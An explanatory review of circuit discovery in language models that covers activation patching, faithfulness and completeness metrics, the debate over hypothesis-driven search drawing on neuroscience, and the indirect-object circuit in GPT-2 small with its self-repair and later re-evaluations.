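# Searching for Circuits in Large Language Models: The Need for Hypotheses and the Use of Neuroscience

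## What a circuit is and what must be decided before looking for one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and gives a score to every possible next word or word fragment. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps that take the trained model from "The Colosseum is in" to "Rome". Training produces those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters, and the steps are not obvious from inspecting the parameters one at a time.

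A circuit is a small part of a network that, researchers claim, carries out a particular computation. The term spread from research on image-recognition networks around 2020, and within a few years researchers were reporting circuits in language models too. A model has far more combinations of parts than anyone can examine, so researchers have to decide beforehand which computation to look for and what terms to describe it in. Neuroscientists have long faced the same sort of decision about brains, and interpretability researchers have adopted some of their experiments, concepts and theories.

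### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models use the same architecture, the transformer. It first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. For example, the surname Dursley becomes "Durs" and "ley" (Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*). At each token's position, the model keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that it updates as it computes. This vector is called the residual stream.

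An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of these models, sets out the order of events. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, passes it through a stack of layers, and converts the result into output scores. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither part overwrites the residual stream. Each computes something from the current vector h and adds the result back in:

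h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum a little. Because the contributions add up, it makes sense to ask what one component contributed, and to remove it.

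Each attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, and each head determines both where to take information from and what to carry over.

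An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its hidden units, called MLP neurons, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function (for instance, one that turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

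At the last position, the model turns the final vector into one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities. Much circuit research tracks the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A logit difference of 3 means the model gives the right answer about twenty times the probability of the wrong one, since e³ is roughly 20.

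### Features, circuits and interventions

Many neurons can each respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. The direction assigns fixed weights to many neurons' values, and the larger the weighted sum, the more strongly the concept is present.

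Networks are usually thought to spread their concepts out like this because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to one another. Davies and Khakzar note that if the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d. The features then interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as few are active at once. Researchers dispute the evidence for superposition in large models.

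A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components (heads, MLP layers, neurons or features) and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that someone claims carries out a particular computation. The best-known small circuit, the induction circuit, has two attention heads. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the first head marks each position with the token that came before it. At the final "Durs", the second head finds the position marked "Durs" and copies the token there, "ley".

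Researchers intervene on a model to find out which parts of its graph matter for a given answer, because looking at the graph does not show this. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. Components that deal with English grammar, or with the fact that the sentence is about a location, have much the same values in both runs, so patching them changes little,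 whereas setting them to zero might well ruin the answer.

The prompt under study is usually called the clean prompt, and the contrasting one the corrupted prompt. The direction of the swap affects the result. Suppose a later component needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, whereas corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer, but corrupting only A in a clean run changes nothing, which makes A seem to do nothing. This second arrangement occurs in real models. When an experimenter ablates a component, later ones may compensate, an effect called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation replaced about 70 per cent of the lost effect. The component then looks much less important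 than it is, though its effect usually remains visible.

### How to score a circuit, and how many there are to score

Once someone proposes a circuit, the standard test is to leave it working normally and give every component outside it the value from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

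In an invented example, the score is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The full model scores 4.0 on the clean prompt. On the corrupted prompt it gives "Paris" the higher logit and scores −2.0. With only the circuit working normally, the score is 2.8. Faithfulness is (2.8 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 4.8 / 6.0 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

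*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses this formula and notes that its values can fall outside that range. A circuit that scored 4.6 would have a faithfulness of 1.1, which can happen when the omitted components were pushing the model away from the right answer. A circuit that scored −2.6 would have a faithfulness of −0.1.

Papers also use "faithfulness" for other quantities. The course notes *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) give the definition from an early and influential study as the full model's score minus the circuit's, so smaller is better. In the invented case, this is 1.2. Other papers divide the circuit's score by the model's and leave out the corrupted baseline, which gives 70 per cent. So 0.8, 1.2 and 70 per cent may all describe the same circuit, and comparing faithfulness across papers requires some care.

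The full model always has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so the score means little without the circuit's size. Researchers want a small circuit that scores high, but even a small model has too many possible circuits to test them all. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each of the 144 heads is either in the circuit or out of it, which makes 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible subsets. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

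That count leaves out the MLPs and the connections. Rai and colleagues put the number of edges at around 10⁴ in GPT-2 small and 10⁶ in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters. With ten thousand edges, the number of possible subsets has about three thousand digits. Practical methods avoid searching them all by scoring each edge's importance separately and keeping the highest-ranked edges until faithfulness reaches a target, often 80 per cent. This does not guarantee the best circuit, and formal results show that several versions of the search problem are computationally hard. Researchers must also decide what the edges are supposed to be important for before they can score them.

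### Five choices

Anyone searching for a circuit makes five choices, whether or not they state them: the behaviour to explain, the contrasting prompts, the score, the units that serve as nodes, and the form an acceptable explanation takes.

Researchers usually specify the behaviour with a dataset, such as a few hundred prompts that require addition. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to specify more than this. For example, they define factual recall as completing a triple of subject, relation and attribute when the attribute is missing, within a stated domain such as political geography. They also distinguish what a model does from the capacity that produces it. A network that sorts pictures of animals from pictures of objects may have an abstract notion of an animal or may rely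 on the backgrounds, and a search for "the animal circuit" would return something in either case.

Even a careful description of a task may cover several computations, so giving a dataset one label is weak evidence that the model uses one mechanism for it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with prompts from two sentence templates. Circuits for prompts with the same template overlapped heavily, but circuits for prompts with different templates shared almost nothing. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on the other. It did in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Their circuits shared many edges even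 in the 7 failures (the median overlap was 0.45, where 1 means identical), so the near-total separation in the first experiment may be an extreme case.

A high faithfulness score does not reveal that a dataset mixes different tasks, either. When Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed addition with a task about which object is in which box, the search returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes.

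The choice of contrasting prompts determines which part of a computation becomes visible. Consider the invented prompt "Anna lives in Lima. Boris lives in Oslo. Anna's country is", whose answer is "Peru". Suppose the model produces this answer with three parts. Some MLP neurons add each city's country at that city's position. A group of "name heads" carries the name in the last sentence to the final position. A copying head uses that name to pick the right city and copies its country into the output. An experimenter runs this clean prompt and replaces one part at a time with its value from a contrasting prompt.

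| Contrasting prompt | Its answer | City neurons | Name heads | Copying head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna lives in Lima. Boris lives in Oslo. Boris's country is | Norway | no effect | effect | effect |
| Anna lives in Cairo. Boris lives in Oslo. Anna's country is | Egypt | effect | no effect | effect |
| Clara lives in Cairo. David lives in Rome. David's country is | Italy | effect | effect | effect |

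In the first row, the city neurons cannot show any effect because the two prompts are identical up to the last sentence. A transformer's activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position, so the experimenter replaces the city neurons' activations with identical values. Someone who used only this contrast would report a circuit for looking things up by name and miss the model's use of geography, while someone who used only the second would report a circuit for geography and miss the name heads. The third contrast detects all the parts but doesn't distinguish between them. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow contrasts like the first two while exploring and broad ones to check a finished hypothesis.

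Real searches show the effect, though unevenly. In experiments on Google's model Gemma-2-2B, *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrasting ones. On a task about toxic text, switching to ordinary web text reduced the overlap between the sets of edges to 0.07. Yet steering the model with either circuit had similar effects, so the searches may have found different parts of the same thing. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with the user, the method produced nothing usable when the contrasting text lacked the multiple-choice format. The choice of contrast mattered less in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of repeated segments in a protein model. Different contrasts recovered a shared core of components and changed the circuit's size more than its mechanism. Repetition in a protein sequence is an unusually well-defined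 target, which may have helped.

Researchers must also decide what to replace an activation with. Using its average over many prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, which setting it to zero would remove. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched in every respect. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so changing the ablation changes what the circuit is required to do.

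Researchers must then choose a score. Besides the logit difference, they have used the probability of the right answer, its rank among the top few answers, and the distance between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's. In the invented example, a component that raised the logits of all country names equally would not change the logit difference between "Peru" and "Norway". The logit difference is therefore useful for studying how the model picks the right country, but can mislead someone studying why it answers with a country at all. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends the logit difference partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer.

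Many searches have used whole attention heads and MLP layers as units, because there are few enough of them to handle. Davies and Khakzar warn that a search restricted to attention heads will miss whatever the MLPs do. Finer units have other drawbacks. A single neuron may respond to unrelated things, and to get features, researchers have to train a second model, a sparse dictionary, to re-express activations as a few active features. Neuroscience contributed a good deal to the mathematics of sparse dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers broke natural images down into sparse building blocks and found that the blocks resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

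Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis and that researchers should test it. They too use evidence from neuroscience. Scientists studying the prefrontal cortex excluded every cell that was selective on its own, and could still decode an animal's task from the joint activity of the remaining cells. A study of single cells would have located the information in the wrong place, or at least in too few places. Other experiments, on artificial networks, have found single units that do matter, so researchers should check neighbouring levels rather than assume that bigger units are better.

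Finally, researchers must decide what would count as an explanation. The least demanding answer is a list of components whose removal hurts performance. Vilas and colleagues regard such lists as incomplete because they leave out what each part does and in what order. They cite research on factual recall, where locating the layers that carried a fact did not tell researchers how to edit it successfully. Hu and colleagues describe a sharper case in zebra finches, where briefly silencing a certain brain region stops the song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream regions, so its effect was weaker evidence of the region's own function than it seemed.

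A stricter standard requires an algorithm, with a role for every component and a prediction about what should change when a component fails to perform its role. Researchers also differ on scope. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits meant to reproduce a capability across a dataset from circuits that trace the model's decision on one prompt. An account of the second kind can be correct for its prompt but explain very little about the model's decisions on other prompts.

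### Whether the search needs a theory first

The model's parameters do not determine these choices. This is the core of the argument that circuit research needs a theory of what the model computes. Proponents usually put the argument in the terms of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s. As Davies and Khakzar summarise it, Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes the goal, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system encodes the inputs and outputs and the steps by which it gets from one to the other. The level of implementation describes how physical or software parts carry out those steps. Marr's own illustration, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes up, was that one cannot find out why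 birds fly by studying only feathers, because one needs some aerodynamics to know what feathers are for.

For the prompt about Anna, the computational-level description is that the model receives pairs of people and cities, plus one name, and returns a country. At least two algorithms would do this and give identical outputs. The model could convert every city to its country and then select one by name, as in the invented circuit above, or select the city by name and convert only that one. A search should find the conversion at the cities' positions if the model uses the first algorithm, and after the lookup by name if it uses the second. A researcher who has thought of both can pick contrasting prompts and positions that tell them apart. Without either hypothesis, the researcher may collect a list of important components and not know what they show about the algorithm.

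Vilas and colleagues support the argument with an example from speech research. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood what each structure contributes only after someone proposed, on theoretical grounds, the steps the computation should involve.

It is less clear how far this helps with language models. The speech researchers had theories to draw on, but there is no agreed list of steps for most of what a language model does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that nobody has a mechanistic account of how people produce text either. A borrowed theory may also not match how the model works. They mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circular scale, as on a clock face. Researchers recognised only afterwards that it used Fourier transforms, which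 break a signal into waves. If they had searched for the carrying of digits that people learn at school, they would not have found it.

Davies and Khakzar add that, to their knowledge, every circuit identified in a real language model by 2024 had required a full description of its algorithm before the search began. They exempt "toy" models trained to be interpreted, including the one that performs clock-face addition. If they were right, circuit research could confirm ideas about large models but not discover an algorithm that no one had thought of.

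The claim was arguably too strong even then. Automated methods from 2023 took a dataset and a score as input and did not require a written algorithm, although their developers mostly tested them on known circuits. Later work contradicts the claim more clearly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review that places circuit analysis at Marr's algorithmic level, describes attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. The features come from a trained dictionary, and people label and group them after the graph exists, so no one has to write down an algorithm beforehand. The review reports that researchers used this method to find that a model writing verse picks candidate rhymes before it begins the line that will end in one.

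Rai and colleagues question a different assumption, that one mechanism handles the whole dataset. They call the usual workflow "hypothesis-driven" because it makes this assumption. They instead compute which edges matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and search for one circuit per group, treating the groups as hypotheses. When they mixed two tasks without labels in GPT-2 small, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. On subtler differences, it did no better overall than splitting the prompts at random, and within a single task the researchers had to supply the number of groups.

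So researchers no longer need a full algorithm before they start searching. A weaker version of the observation still holds, because both methods start with prompts and a score that a person chose, and units that a person or a trained dictionary supplied.

Some researchers think it is dangerous to start with a theory. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) defends studying small pieces of a network without one, because he thinks a top-down search will turn up illusory support for almost any plausible idea. He gives the example of an image model with a detector for dogs' heads. In the layer before that detector appears, other detectors already respond to snouts, fur and eyes. A researcher who trains a simple classifier on that earlier layer will seem to find a dog-head detector there, because those features together predict a dog's head very well. The researcher then mistakes a correlation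 for confirmation of the hypothesis. Olah argues that researchers who work up from small circuits can establish whether each statement about them is true and build larger claims on those statements.

Vilas and colleagues reply that work without a theory still rests on unstated assumptions, because somebody chose which component to disturb, how to disturb it and which behaviour to record. They point to the large projects that set out to map the brain's wiring, expecting this to lead to explanations of thought, and that in one critic's words "overpromised and underdelivered". The comparison is imperfect because a wiring map records only connections, while an interpretability researcher can read every activation in a model, change any of them and rerun the experiment as often as needed. But the difficulty of searching such a large space applies fully to models, and it gets worse as they grow.

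In practice, the two camps are closer than their stated positions suggest. Heimersheim and Nanda describe researchers moving between an exploratory mode, in which they patch components one by one to find hypotheses, and a confirmatory mode, in which they patch everything outside a proposed circuit at once and check whether the behaviour survives. On that account, a hypothesis can come from a theory, a sweep over all the heads or a lucky guess. Its origin matters less than whether the later test could have shown it to be false. Vilas and colleagues express this standard as a question for researchers to ask about their methods: if the proposed mechanism were absent, how likely is it that the experiment would have shown that?

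## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: an algorithm proposed by people and tested

In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Interpretability in the Wild*, an account of how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause. The group attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads and proposed a role for each. Less than two years later, Miller and colleagues called it the most studied circuit in any language model, and researchers have continued to re-examine it.

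### The task and the proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is a natural piece of English and because a short algorithm solves it:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The hypothesis therefore came from researchers thinking about the task and drawing on earlier work on transformers, which had already described induction heads. Neuroscience and theories of how people understand grammar contributed little to it. The algorithm doesn't use the idea of an indirect object, and it works only because every prompt repeats the name of the person who gives something away. The researchers did compare their approach to biology's use of model organisms, where close study of one species leads to discoveries that apply to others.

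They generated prompts from 15 templates, using first names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a short list of common words. Every filler was a single token, so that positions lined up across prompts, and the first two names could come in either order. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent, probably because it requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

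The researchers also filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", so that no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This average preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name occurred twice. An average over the original prompts would have kept the information that some name was repeated, because they all repeat one.

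### Tracing the computation backwards

In ordinary activation patching, everything after the patched head can respond to the change. The experimenter can't tell whether the head affected the answer directly or by way of other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its three-name counterpart, and save all the activations.
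2. Run the original prompt again with one head, the sender, set to its three-name value. Hold every other head at its original value, but let the MLPs recompute. Record what now reaches a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or the query of a later head.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it respond. The fall in the logit difference shows how much the path from sender to receiver matters.

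The researchers started from the output and took the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Patching heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 lowered it (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero). Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally work against the right answer.

The three helpful heads attend strongly to "Mary" from the last position, so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

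To find out what makes the name movers attend to "Mary", the researchers made the name movers' queries the receiver. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend from the last position to the second "John". Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

They then looked for heads that send information to the S-inhibition heads. Two of the heads they found attend from the second "John" back to the first. Two others attend to the word after the first "John", "went", as induction heads do. In a last round of path patching, they found the two earlier heads, called previous-token heads, that these induction heads rely on.

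| Class | Heads | Position where it acts | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and where it began |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | same as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
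| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | names, in varying proportions | replaces ablated name movers |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurry attention patterns, and the researchers called them "fuzzy" members of their classes. They also said they ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, such as confirming from the weights that these heads copy positions.

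### What the simple algorithm left out

The three steps do not specify what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name "John" or the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts. When they took them from a prompt that began "When John and Mary", with John still the giver, the repeated name was the same but its first position had changed. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model now preferred "John". When they took the outputs from a prompt with different names in the original order, it fell only to 2.45. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried fairly well:

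logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here *position* is 1 if the repeated name first appears in its original place and −1 if the two places are swapped. *Name* is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. So the model mainly avoids a place in the sentence and, to a lesser extent, a particular name.

Lengthening the start of the prompt made no difference, so the position signal must encode relative position. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but did not settle this. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes it as encoding whether "John" came before or after "Mary".

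The induction heads also had an unexpected function, which was to give later heads a pointer to the first "John". If the induction heads worked as in the "Dursley" example, they would instead predict "went" after the second "John". A researcher who assumed that a head has the same function wherever it appears would have misunderstood this part of the circuit.

The algorithm also has no step for lowering the score of the right answer, yet heads 10.7 and 11.10 do this consistently. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty in training when it is wrong.

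To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers ablated the three they had found. They expected the behaviour to break down, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They ran path patching again on the ablated model, found other heads now writing the right name, and chose the eight with the largest effects as backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble the original name movers, two normally copy both names about equally, and two pay more attention to "John".

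### How well the circuit scored

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's. The model's was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance. They ablated only attention heads, though, and left every MLP working. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little damage, but ablating all of them except the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs whose role the researchers did not explain.

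They also realised that a circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either one is enough. A circuit with only one route would match the model perfectly. To detect this, they proposed a test of completeness. Remove the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compare the logit differences F that remain:

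incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should give a small value for every choice of K. In the example with two routes, removing the known route would leave nothing in the circuit, while the model would perform as before.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. The gap was small when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers couldn't explain why removing them together produced such a large gap.

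Their test of minimality checks for unnecessary heads. For each head v, they looked for some set K whose removal makes v matter:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed the test, some only barely. Once the other name movers and the negative heads were removed, taking out backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1 per cent of the full model's score. The test is fairly lenient, since the experimenters could choose K separately for each head.

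A simpler circuit of 13 heads omits the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Judged on faithfulness alone, the omitted heads, half of the full circuit, look unnecessary. The completeness test shows what they are for, because removing the name movers damages the simpler circuit far more than it damages the model. On the hardest completeness test, however, both circuits did about equally badly.

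The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause. This experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis, so it is more persuasive than the faithfulness score. But it supports only the general idea that the model detects repetition, and the researchers admitted that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

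### Self-repair and the meaning of an ablation

The backup heads were the first known case of self-repair in a language model, and they show why an ablation result can be ambiguous. A researcher who ablated the three name movers and saw the logit difference fall by only 5 per cent might well conclude that they hardly matter. Path patching, which holds the other heads fixed, ranks these three as the largest contributors to the right answer. The results differ because ablation measures how much the model depends on the name movers once the backup heads have compensated, while path patching measures what they contribute in the intact model.

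Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this difference into a measurement. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right token. Their formula is:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the amount that later components restore.

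Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better with the head removed. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often still work despite this, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. But a component near the cut-off could easily be wrongly included or left out.

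Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout may contribute to it but isn't necessary.

The negative heads provide part of the explanation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components may predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This rule accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's output.

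In the prompt about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so the negative heads suppress it. Ablating the name movers weakens this prediction, and the negative heads then suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. On this account, the heads apply their usual rule to a changed input, so the model doesn't need a mechanism for detecting the damage.

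The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, and more when the name movers are ablated. Rushing and Nanda also saw them copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. The name "backup" is therefore misleading, since these heads do the same job on other text, though they are mostly idle on this set of prompts.

Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from any head or MLP. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

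Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that ablation is too blunt to reveal the rule, because it shows a component's response at only one strength of intervention. They varied the strength of an upstream signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between the two contrasting prompts) to −1 (the signal from the opposite prompt). They then measured how much a later component contributed to the answer, and fitted a straight line:

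contribution = a + γλ

A hypothetical head with a = 0.3 and γ = −0.8 contributes 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 in normal operation, which works against the right answer. With the upstream signal removed, it contributes 0.3. The same linear function of the upstream signal gives both values, though an experimenter who had only these two measurements might say that the head had switched on to help.

Most of their evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. This agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found about the negative heads, but it is weaker support for a single explanation of self-repair because the other three heads did not follow the line.

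### Later tests of the circuit

Researchers have since built circuits for this task automatically and applied formal statistical tests to the original one. Others have repeated its evaluation by hand with small changes. Miller and colleagues found that the score of 87 per cent depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues had measured it. The score fell when they used activations from individual three-name prompts instead of an average, or ablated heads at every token position instead of only where the circuit excluded them. Some combinations of methods gave scores below zero. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the median well above 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues consider that result especially worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections should have been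 the fairest test.

How closely the circuit appears to match the model also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1, averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50 + 200) / 2, or 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues examined individual prompts and found a wide spread, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where its logit difference is larger than the model's offset prompts where it is smaller.

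uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst cases. They compared the full output probabilities of the model and the circuit using KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. Over a million pairs of original and three-name prompts, matched for place and object, the average was 0.59 but the worst was 8.83. In one of the bad cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model correctly continues with "Stephen", while the circuit confidently repeats "Jacob".

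When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the three-name prompt mention a different place and object, the average rose to 5.15. The three-step algorithm ignores places and objects, so if it were complete, this change should have made little difference. Results were especially bad for prompts with "kiss" and "necklace", and they suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. But they compared only eight objects, and "basketball" also appears repeatedly among the worst cases.

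The circuit has been more useful as a guide to other behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same classes of heads in the larger GPT-2 medium. They then studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks contained 32 different heads in total, 25 of which were in both. On the colour task, though, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, the negative head was mostly inactive, and the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time.

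Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters had in effect marked which answers to avoid. The better evidence is that the name movers, further on in the model, attended less to the wrong colours and promoted the right one more strongly, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. So at least the link between inhibition heads and name movers seems to be a general way of choosing among options in the text.

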